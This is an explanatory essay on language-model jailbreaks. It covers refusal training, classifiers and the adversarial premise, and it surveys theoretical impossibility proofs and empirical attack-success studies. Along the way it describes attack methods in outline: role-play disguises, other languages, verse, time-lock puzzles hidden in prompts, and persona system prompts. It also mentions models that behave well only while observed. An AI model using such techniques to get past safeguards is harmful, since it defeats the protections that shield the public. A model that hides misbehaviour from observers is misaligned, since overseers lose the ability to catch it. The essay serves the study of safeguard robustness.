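# What persistent language-model jailbreaks show about safeguard robustness

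## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the claim they are said to support

Language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computer networks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. People have kept finding jailbreaks since ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Some writers on AI safety take this record as support for a general claim, the adversarial premise, that a safeguard must hold against a search for its flaws because a capable optimizer will carry out such a search.

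Suppose a publisher trains its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. When a reader asks who the murderer is, the chatbot declines. The reader then asks it to play a retired inspector reminiscing about the case, and in that role it names the murderer. The training covered the plain question but did not carry over to the disguised one. The reader did not change the model or break into any system. In *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, Kumari traces such failures to a conflict between two objectives, since developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

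### The safeguards

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Testers send the model forbidden requests, raters score refusals highly, and the model generalizes imperfectly to requests nobody tried.

A safety classifier is a separate detector that checks prompts, outputs or the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and can block a response. OpenaI ran such a filter alongside ChatGPT from launch and warned users that it would miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a more recent, two-stage design. A lightweight probe of the activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges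 to a stronger classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. Together, the two stages add about 1% to the computation required.

Developers have to decide how strict to make the classifier. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin leads to over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests.

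Companies monitor accounts for suspicious activity across a user's conversations and ban the user if they find it. This is how Anthropic discovered that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, according to a New York Times report in The Indian Express. Companies also limit access to models. Anthropic at first gave only a small number of organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually skilled at finding software vulnerabilities.

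Layered safeguards combine all of these, so an attacker must defeat several. They depend on the developer running the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can also remove the refusal training.

### Describing a jailbreak

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow one unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour. Definitions of the boundary vary. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Davies reserves "universal" for techniques that reliably yield accurate harmful help over many exchanges. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft zero-to-three rating scale in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak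 scores zero for scope if it works for a single action or target, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyber-attack.

The distinction mattered on 12 June 2026, when the US government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody until 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the field, noted that Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the order "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one. Both statements can be true, but either one alone gives readers the wrong idea of how well the safeguards held.

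Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the prohibited help, as judged by a stated grader. In one test that Kumari reports, Anthropic tried 10,000 jailbreak prompts on a model, and its classifiers reduced the rate from 86% to 4.4%. About 440 prompts still worked. Someone drawing at random from the same collection would expect a success after about 23 tries, though account monitoring could detect the failed attempts. The rate depends on the choice of prompts, and it can be much higher under an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence.

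Developers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its developer's permission. In a bug bounty, the developer also invites outsiders to look for flaws and pays them for those they report.

### Where the adversarial premise comes from

Computer security has long judged systems by what an attacker could make them do. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, named this habit the "security mindset" and contrasted it with that of engineers, who think about how to make things work rather than how to make them fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

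Much of the rest of the dialogue depends on a small calculation. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has about a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of causing a failure, and testing a billion random inputs a second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find the first one. Fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the Big Bang. Ordinary testing would never find the fault, but an intelligent adversary who understands the program might find it almost immediately. A low failure rate in normal use is therefore no evidence that the program is safe against someone trying to make it fail.

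Yudkowsky then extends the argument in the way that matters for AI. "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part," his security professional says. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined, whether or not a hostile person is behind it. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, which he published a day later, applies this idea to new kinds of system under "potentially adverse optimization pressures". The argument assumes that the system can misbehave in some way. If it can't, as the dialogue itself states, the attacker's intelligence is irrelevant.

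He also described what a good defence looks like. A programmer worried about theft of the password file might encrypt it and hide the key, then hide the key to the key. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash, a scrambled value that can confirm a password but cannot reproduce it, and so no longer needs to assume that nobody reads the file. *Security Mindset*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, generalises this into a standard that a secure system needs a positive argument for its security, with few assumptions, each close to certain.

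On this view, extra lines of defence are welcome as long as one main line is meant to hold by itself. Yudkowsky distrusted relying on several weak defences because they tend to fail together. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand, but if the same attacks get past all three, they would together miss one in ten. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times, about the company's own layers, that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." How much protection the layers provide together depends on whether that is true, which is an empirical question.

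### ChatGPT as a test case

ChatGPT was the first large public test of the premise. OpenAI had conceded at launch that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions, and users were posting examples within days. In December 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, read these examples as proof that the leading AI companies could not control their products. He argued that OpenAI had tried hard, using the best methods anyone had, and people still got around them. He compared this with an experiment at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that trained a story-writing model to avoid violence. Redwood had to find and penalize some 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate. If every further halving took another 6,000, a thousandfold reduction would need about 60,000, and the rate would still not be zero.

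He also doubted that greater intelligence would be a remedy, since ChatGPT could explain why it ought not to give a certain answer and then give it. A column in Communications of the ACM similarly called the guardrails "lipstick on an amoral pig", on the grounds that the model works by surface similarity between strings of words and never reasons about right and wrong.

In his essay, Alexander expected OpenAI to do fairly well eventually, perhaps reaching "the usual level of computer security", where an intelligence service and a few obsessives can get in and everybody else uses the product as intended. He was alarmed about later systems, for which a single failure would be a disaster, or which would behave well under observation and badly afterwards. The jailbreaks of 2022 were evidence about the reliability of training, but hardly about models that hide their intentions, since ChatGPT,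 as he said, was too limited to strategize about its own training. The examples were also a selected sample, because people post the prompts that work.

### Three claims in one

The adversarial premise is really three claims, and each could be true while the next is false.

1. Flaws remain after training. Among all the prompts a user could type, some still get the prohibited help from the safeguarded model. One working jailbreak is enough to establish this for a given model, while failure to find one proves very little.

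2. An affordable search finds them. A flaw that takes longer to find than anyone will spend is no danger in practice. Affordability depends on the attacker's skill, money and access, and on how much each failed attempt reveals about the next one to try. It also changes over time, because defenders make the search harder and better tools make it cheaper.

3. A model's own optimization would find them as human attackers do. Optimization pressure is repeated selection for whatever scores well, by a training process or by a system pursuing a goal. Nobody has to want the failure. A model that earns reward for finishing tasks might come upon a gap in its restrictions simply because the quickest route runs through it.

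Ordinary jailbreaks show that safeguards have flaws and how much effort it takes to find them. They bear on a model's own optimization only by analogy, because in each case a person wanted the forbidden answer and went looking for it. The wider conclusion of MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* is about superintelligence, and it needs more support than the fact that people can trick chatbots.

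### Two rival readings

One alternative explanation for jailbreaks is that developers could block far more requests than they do but choose not to, because the same question about a virus or a network can come from a criminal or from someone doing an honest job. LayerX, a security firm, found in 2026 that a few plain sentences would get Claude to attack a computer network. The gap was still open weeks after the firm reported it because, according to The Indian Express, closing it could also stop companies from testing their own defences. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes deliberately loosening a classifier, which then blocked many fewer harmless biology questions. *FORTRESS* (2025), which tested models on 500 expert-written adversarial prompts and a harmless version of each, found that the balance between risk and usefulness differed between models. Developer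 choice plainly explains some gaps. It would fail as a general explanation if jailbreaks kept working on requests that a developer is so determined to block that it accepts refusing many harmless questions too.

The other alternative, taken from security practice, is to judge a safeguard by how long it takes to break and who will bother, since every lock can be picked. Schneier's *Mickens on Security* repeats a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that there are only two threat models, Mossad and not-Mossad, and that a good password deals with the second. A commenter on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* argued more seriously that a firm losing a small, steady sum to fraud each year may be right to refuse the elaborate precautions its experts want. Davies's results give a reason to take this view of AI safeguards. His team has broken every model it tested, but the time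 needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. If only the existence of a flaw counted, those two models would be equally bad, which is hard to believe. The comparison with fraud works only while losses stay small and recoverable. It is much less reassuring where one successful jailbreak could kill a great many people, or where finding jailbreaks is about to become far easier.

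### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory can show that flaws must remain in a whole class of systems, if the real systems satisfy its assumptions. It usually doesn't show how long it would take to find a flaw.

Controlled tests run the same attacks on many models, so the results can be compared. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, tested 39 models, and all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than on their ordinary safety ratings. Models can also differ widely from one another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026, reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest of four leading models, while the testers found none against the two strongest with the attacks they ran.

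Bug bounties and public contests give more people a reason to keep trying to break a model's safeguards. If a bounty turns up few jailbreaks, how much that shows about the safeguards depends on how many skilled people took part and what reward they were offered, which the public often cannot find out. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* points out that Anthropic keeps its bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks closed while running an open one for cyber-attacks.

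Independent testers who record their hours and dollars are the best source on how much time and money an attack takes. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, covertly tested four widely used chatbots. All four refused at first but produced attack plans in under 12 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*. Such figures are upper limits, since a more skilful attacker might have needed less time. Automated search, in which software generates and improves the attacks, shows how much less time and money an attack takes when it needs little human labour, though a person still chooses the target.

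Field cases show whether people attack safeguards outside of tests, and what happens when they do, but they undercount misuse because undetected cases go unreported. In training, researchers can observe whether a model under pressure to score well gets past a restriction without being asked to. This is the only evidence that bears directly on a model's own optimization.

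## Theory: why refusals leave gaps and what the impossibility proofs prove

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) argues that jailbreaks result from how language models are trained, and are not just oversights that developers will eventually finish patching. Other researchers have gone further and tried to prove mathematically that some jailbreak must always exist.

### Two causes of jailbreaks

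A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection, which is called pretraining, and then trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks come from two kinds of mismatch between these parts of training.

They called one of them competing objectives. Most of the time, continuing a text plausibly, doing what the user asks and refusing harmful requests do not conflict. An attacker looks for a prompt that makes them conflict. The publisher, for example, wants its chatbot to discuss the novel in detail but keep the ending secret. If a reader asks whether the inspector's final deduction was fair, a good answer reveals the ending, and whether the chatbot gives that answer depends on how strongly training instilled each objective.

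The other cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can handle kinds of input that its refusal training left out. Suppose the publisher's staff wrote all their practice questions in English, but the chatbot also learned Finnish in pretraining. It may understand a question in Finnish and name the murderer, because its refusal training included nothing similar.

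The researchers used the two causes to design new attacks and tried them on the leading models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks worked on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 that came from the developers' own red-teaming. The scoring favored the attacker, since an answer counted if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. The control experiments are better evidence for the theory than the success rates. When the researchers reworded certain prompts so that the instructions no longer conflicted with refusing, GPT-4 stopped giving the prohibited help. This suggests that the conflict had caused the failures, at least in those cases.

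The two causes remain a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, but adds that researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still relies on both causes, and attributes the second to safety training that overfits its limited data.

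If the hypothesis is right, making models bigger will not solve the problem. A larger model trained in the same way still has objectives that can conflict, and because it learns more from pretraining, refusal training could miss more of what it can do. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. But their argument concerns existing training methods, so it does not show that gaps would have to remain if a developer changed the objectives or extended refusal training as fast as the model's abilities grew.

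### Behaviours that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that they must. They treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one of which behaves badly in some particular respect:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is its badly behaved component, and P₊ is its well-behaved component. α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types a prompt. Training can make α tiny, but the theorem applies whenever α is above zero.

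Each sentence of a prompt shifts the balance. Text typical of the bad component makes further text of that kind more likely, much as the opening lines of a limerick make a rhyme more likely. Suppose each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by about e^β, where β measures how easily the two components can be told apart. After s sentences the odds have risen from roughly α to roughly αe^(βs), and the bad component takes over once s passes log(1/α)/β. The full bound has two more terms:

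prompt length = (1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here ε sets how close the model has to come to the bad component's level of behaviour, and length is in sentences.

The prompt length an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. Even the low estimate of 18 means that the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. Yet with ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of only one to seven sentences across these ranges. Making α another thousand times smaller would add less than a sentence and a half. Alexander worried in 2022 about how much training a thousandfold reduction in failures would take. In this theoretical model, even achieving that reduction would do very little to stop an attacker.

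Some common defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs but don't prevent the outcome. If the developer places a fixed instruction ahead of every conversation, the required prompt grows in proportion to the instruction's length. If the system writes n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs a further (log n)/β sentences. Conversation also helps the defender somewhat, because each refusal becomes part of the text the model is continuing and favours the good component.

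Nobody knows how to extract a component like P₋ from a real model, so the researchers tested the theory with a stand-in. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to display a bad trait and sampled text from the copy. About three sentences of that text were enough to make the original model display the trait too. The traits were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from the cases that worry governments. A model can adopt a nasty manner in three sentences without knowing how to do anything dangerous, and the theorem's score measures only how a sentence behaves, not whether technical instructions would work.

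The theorem therefore gives information about the length of the prompt but almost none about how useful the resulting help would be. It provides a method for finding the prompt, but only for someone who can already sample from the bad component. An outsider facing a closed model would have to use an approximation. The prompt would also be conspicuous, because it consists of several sentences of the behaviour the developer wants to prevent, which is what an input classifier is meant to detect.

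The mixture assumption is also open to doubt. Anyone can write a probability distribution as a sum of two others, but the theorem needs a bad component that stays bad whatever the prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one sentence after sentence. Whether a deployed model contains anything like that is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues reply that their stand-ins behaved as the theory predicts, and that Llama's internal representations cluster by good and bad behaviour. They restrict the result to models that developers steer through training and prompts, not methods that alter the activations while the model runs. They also suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory protect a model, but if seven sentences are enough to elicit bad behaviour, such a limit would rule out much ordinary use.

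They also found, as a side result, that β was about five times larger in the model after RLHF than before. In the formula, a larger β means that a shorter prompt is enough to produce bad behaviour, so RLHF might make such behaviour rarer but also easier to elicit. This possibility deserves attention, but they leave it as a conjecture.

### Filters that cost less than the model

Developers put classifiers around their models, and a proof about the model alone does not cover them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it on. The filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights. It must also let innocent prompts through with high probability, so it cannot simply block everything.

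The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996. Anyone can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but opening it takes a set amount of computation. In the original version, the solver starts with a number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number n, and repeats this t times. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers do not help.

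Suppose the filter can run a thousand steps per prompt and the model a million. The model can solve a puzzle that takes a hundred thousand steps, but the filter can't. The paper shows how to work such a puzzle into text that has the same statistical profile as innocent prompts, and constructs a model that recovers the puzzle, solves it and follows the instruction inside. No filter that runs much faster than this model can tell its harmful prompts from innocent ones. A filter that lets through 99% of innocent prompts would also let through about 99% of the harmful ones.

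The obvious objection is that nobody would build the model in the proof. The theorem establishes that filtering fails for at least one model, but not whether Claude or Gemini is such a model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in concluding that the results should hold for any filter-based system.

Ball and colleagues reply that theoretical weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real thefts before. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which took more than $60 million through a flaw that experts had regarded as an edge case. This is a fair warning, although such examples leave out the theoretical flaws that were never exploited. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works on every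 model, so one counterexample is enough. That answers the objection for a regulator that must approve systems it knows nothing about, but it is much less persuasive for a developer filtering its own model, because the developer has some idea of what that model can do. The conference version also reports small-scale tests in which attacks exploiting the difference in computing power generally got past two real filters more often than plain attacks did.

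The assumption that the filter uses less compute than the model is realistic. A filter as powerful as the model would roughly double the compute needed for each answer, and somebody would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers also use less compute than the model, but their first stage reads the model's activations, and the theorem covers only filters that work from outside the model. If a model has decoded a hidden request, a probe of its activations might detect the request even though a filter that reads only the prompt could not. The paper makes a similar point in recommending that auditors get access to a model's internals.

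They prove a separate result for filters that read the model's answers. Such a filter can fail even if it uses more computation than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that saves money by subtly steering the firm away from certain kinds of client. They concede that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise in an answer. Plain instructions for making a bomb are closer to this easy case.

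For the model in the proof, writing a disguised prompt takes about as long as writing an innocent one, and the resulting help would be as good as the model can give. These conclusions are stronger than those of Wolf and colleagues, but they concern a model invented for the proof. The theorem does not specify how long the disguised prompt would have to be on a deployed system. It shows that the input filter will not detect the prompt, but it does not rule out detection through account monitoring or by an operator who notices that a harmless-looking request used an unexpected amount of computation.

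### Gödel and the finite set of guardrails

The broadest of the three results is from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), he argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat it, whatever the AI system's design. The article, published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May 2026, extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

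Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the program can verify. He proves that no checker can verify every true statement about the prompts that the policy forbids. His proof adapts one that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

For any large number n, the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are infinitely many such prompts and only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. If the checker could verify the statement for even one of them, a simple program could search through all prompts and all proofs, stop at the first verified case and output that prompt. The program's length would be a fixed amount plus the few bits needed to write down n, which is 20 bits when n is a million. A program far shorter than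 n bits would then output a prompt that only programs longer than n bits can output, which is a contradiction.

The reasoning does not obviously support the conclusion about jailbreaks. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs. A guardrail has to decide whether a prompt is harmful, which it can do without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print it. The prompts in the proof also come from the set that the policy already blocks. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and the theorem applies to it, yet no prompt gets past it.

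A defender of the result could reply that a chatbot that refuses everything is useless, and that a useful one must accept open-ended language. That is a good reply, but it relies on a different argument. Vassilev also argues informally that language is ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question about history or academic cryptography, or a request for attack instructions, and the context may not show which. Finite rules will misjudge some requests like this. This is a plausible reason to expect gaps, but it is much closer to mismatched generalization than to Gödel's theorems.

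Real models also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. In principle, an enormous table could list the correct decision for every one. Vassilev offers a version of the theorem for this case too, and observes that Earth does not have enough resources to test all the prompts that fit. This limit on testing does not show that every practical guardrail has a flaw an attacker could reach.

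Even if we accept the strong conclusion, it doesn't limit how long the successful prompt is or estimate the work needed to find it. It also doesn't show that the answer would be useful or that the attacker would escape notice. Vassilev himself says that the proof gives attackers no recipe. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* summed up the result with the sentence "Finding that prompt is the only requirement," but finding it may take an attacker a great deal of work.

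Vassilev told NIST that the goal is a state where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He wants red teams to search constantly for new adversarial prompts, developers to update their guardrails in response, and organizations to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. In his account, an update cannot make a system permanently safe, but it can stop old prompts from working and force attackers to search for new ones.

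This advice is sensible even without the theorem. Like the lock comparison, it treats a safeguard as good enough if breaking it takes more resources than the attacker has. But it is hard to know what resources attackers have. According to Vassilev, finding an unknown flaw in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state, whereas an attack on a chatbot can be written in ordinary language. He also notes that once hackers find a flaw in one company's system, somebody soon exploits it in others that share the weakness. Later attackers therefore need far fewer resources than the first, who had to find the flaw.

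### A flaw that exists and a flaw someone can find

Encryption shows that an attack can be certain to succeed eventually and still be impractical. Trying every possible key will open any file locked with a 128-bit key, but a machine testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Nobody regards the existence of this attack as a defect, because decades of effort have produced no method fast enough to threaten a well-designed cipher.

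Refusal training has no comparable record behind it. Blind search would be hopeless here too, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, but the people who jailbroke ChatGPT guessed what kinds of request its training had missed. Wei and colleagues later showed that a theory of those gaps leads to better guesses. The theorems don't provide a lower bound, which would prove that even a clever attacker needs some minimum amount of effort. Without one, the length of a short successful prompt doesn't tell us whether it is easy or hard to find.

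The theorems also describe only the prompt that works and leave out the failed attempts before it, which account monitoring might catch.

The proofs address the first claim of the adversarial premise, that flaws remain. They support it best where training has left a distinct bad behaviour at low probability, or where a filter that uses little compute guards a model it cannot inspect. They provide little evidence for the second claim, that a practical search will find the flaws, because a theorem that some jailbreak exists holds equally for a model that Davies's team broke in minutes and one that took them hours.

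## Tests of refusal training without outer filters

The most direct way to test refusal training is to attack the model without classifiers, account monitoring or access limits, so that every refusal comes from the model itself. Only the developer can be sure of running this test on a closed model. Outsiders reach closed models through the company's service, where a hidden filter may block some answers, so their results can make the refusal training look better than it is. Open models don't have this problem because outsiders can run them themselves.

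### Basic attacks and verse

In April 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested five language models already in public use. It published the results in May without naming the models. The testers checked whether each model complied with harmful requests and whether its answers were correct and complete. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the institute found every model it tested "highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", and some gave harmful answers without any attempt to get around their safeguards. The exact count is unclear, because Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* put the number of vulnerable chatbots at four. The jailbreak tests may have left out one of the five. The attacks were simple, and finding a flaw in these models took very little search.

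Eighteen months later, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into verse and sent each one as a single message to 25 open and closed models (The Indian Express later reported 31). Handwritten poems got the prohibited help 62% of the time on average, and automatically converted requests about 43%, both well above the rates for prose. The rate was over 90% for some developers' models. The handwritten poems were a curated set, so 62% is not the rate for poems in general. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalization would still predict the result, since the models could read verse but their refusal training had apparently not carried over to it.

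### Thirteen attacks on ten models

To compare models, researchers have to run the same set of attacks on all of them. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 published attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark from early 2024, and limited conversational attacks to 20 turns. GPT-4o graded the answers, a second model checked the grades, and human reviewers settled disagreements.

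The table gives the attack success rates that Xu and colleagues measured, in percent.

| Model | Year | Average of 13 attacks | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 2024 | 16.8 | 0 | 68.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 23.2 | 1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 23.6 | 0 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | 35.1 | 0 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 41.6 | 11 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 56.6 | 14 | 96 |
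| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 59.2 | 9.5 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61.6 | 21 | 99 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 61.8 | 10 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 61.9 | 23 | 91 |

The averages show progress at some companies. One attack that worked on 95% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo never worked against o1-mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, and worked on only 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the same attack worked on 99% of requests against DeepSeek-V3 and 95% against Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B came out two years after GPT-3.5 Turbo and its average was about as bad, so a later release date or greater capability doesn't guarantee better refusals.

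The last column matters more to an attacker than the average, because an attacker can use whichever of the 13 methods works best. On each of the ten models, at least one attack worked on 64% or more of the requests. Two attacks never worked on o1-mini, the model with the best average, but another worked more than two-thirds of the time. This is good evidence for the first claim of the adversarial premise, that flaws remain after training. It also supports the second, that a practical search finds them, since all 13 attacks were already in the published literature. The attacks were quick to run too, with average times against Llama 3 8B ranging from about 10 seconds to 11 minutes.

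Even these rates may understate the danger from an attacker who tries again. Xu and colleagues took 12 questions and used each attack to generate ten prompts per question. The attack with the highest average success rate was the least consistent, and its ten prompts gave mixed results on every question. A developer might count some of those outcomes as refusals, but an attacker who can retry needs only one prompt to work.

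Xu and colleagues suggest that some models did much better because their developers had trained them to reason about safety rules before answering, had done more red-teaming and had combined several defences. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary any of these factors. The three models with the lowest averages are also all closed, and the researchers could reach them only through the companies' own services, so filters may explain some of the difference.

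### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI publishes jailbreak results for its models with their filters switched off. Two sets of these results from 2026, about two months apart, look very different.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, describes a test in which automated attackers, derived from the company's own red-teaming, probe the model in conversation and adapt to its answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship, performed about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. The company's main improvements at this point were in the layers around the model, including new classifiers.

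OpenAI put more work into the model itself for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, or to about a fifth of its earlier level.

OpenAI attributes the gain to "new training techniques" and has revealed little about them, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) offers some clues. OpenAI has attacker models, including GPT-Red, which learned to find new attacks by playing against a defending model. The card distinguishes between attackers that supplied training data and a "held-out" attacker that did not, so at least part of the method must have been to generate attacks automatically and train Astra to refuse them. OpenAI describes this approach more openly for prompt injection, in which a web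 page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the model. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with users whose accounts the company has flagged as high-risk.

Some of the improvement from 59% to 91.5% may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI built the fixed test sets in the system card from prompts that attacker models had written to beat earlier GPT models, and it says that lower scores for those earlier models are to be expected. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, but their failures are unrelated. On a test set containing only prompts that beat the older model, the older model will fail every time and the newer one about 10% of the time. The newer model would seem to fail a tenth as often, even though the two are equally robust. If the cyber set in *Path to Astra* was built the same way, the gap between 59% and 91.5% overstates the progress.

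The results against held-out attackers are better evidence. One of these attackers wrote half the prompts in each fixed set, so a model that had only memorized its training attacks would do worse on that half. The system card also includes a conversational test with attackers that, according to OpenAI, were quite different from those used in training, and Astra did better than earlier models on it too. That suggests Astra learned something more general from its training than a list of known tricks. But all of these results come from OpenAI, which built the attackers, decided what counted as a harmful answer, and published the scores while launching the product.

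The conversational test has a stricter scoring rule than the 91.5% figure. For a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If every attempt were independent and the model resisted each with probability r, its chance of holding out would be

rⁿ

With r at 0.915, a model would refuse all of ten attempts about 41% of the time and all of fifty about 1% of the time. With r at 0.59, it would refuse all of ten attempts about 0.5% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse certain requests however the attacker words them, so these chances probably fall more slowly in practice. But the calculation shows why a refusal rate above 90% can be a large improvement and still be a poor defence against a persistent attacker if nothing else stops them from trying again.

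The GPT-5.6 results also allow a rough comparison between ordinary use and attack. OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's turns would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. On the cyber jailbreak set, the same model failed on 41% of requests, a rate thousands of times higher. The ratio means little, because the two figures concern different kinds of harm and the jailbreak prompts were chosen to be hard. But rare failures in normal use and frequent ones under attack are what one would expect from Yudkowsky's calculation.

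### Changing the system prompt

Most robustness tests use the model in its default state, but businesses that run chatbots usually add a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation and tells the model, for example, to act as a translator or a maths teacher. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked whether such ordinary instructions change how well a model resists attack.

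The researchers used three existing attacks to generate prompts against each of seven open models in its default state. They then replayed the same prompts after giving the model one of five personality descriptions, such as a conscientious or an extraverted one, none of which mentioned safety. Without a jailbreak, no model complied with the harmful requests in any state, so the descriptions did not disable refusals by themselves.

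With the jailbreaks, personality changed the results a lot. One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of requests (1 of 50) in the default state and 58% (29 of 50) under one of the personalities. Personality could also lower the success rate, as with a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 54% to 2%. The researchers then tried 15 role prompts that users had shared online, on a model where the attack succeeded 14% of the time by default. These prompts changed the rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points.

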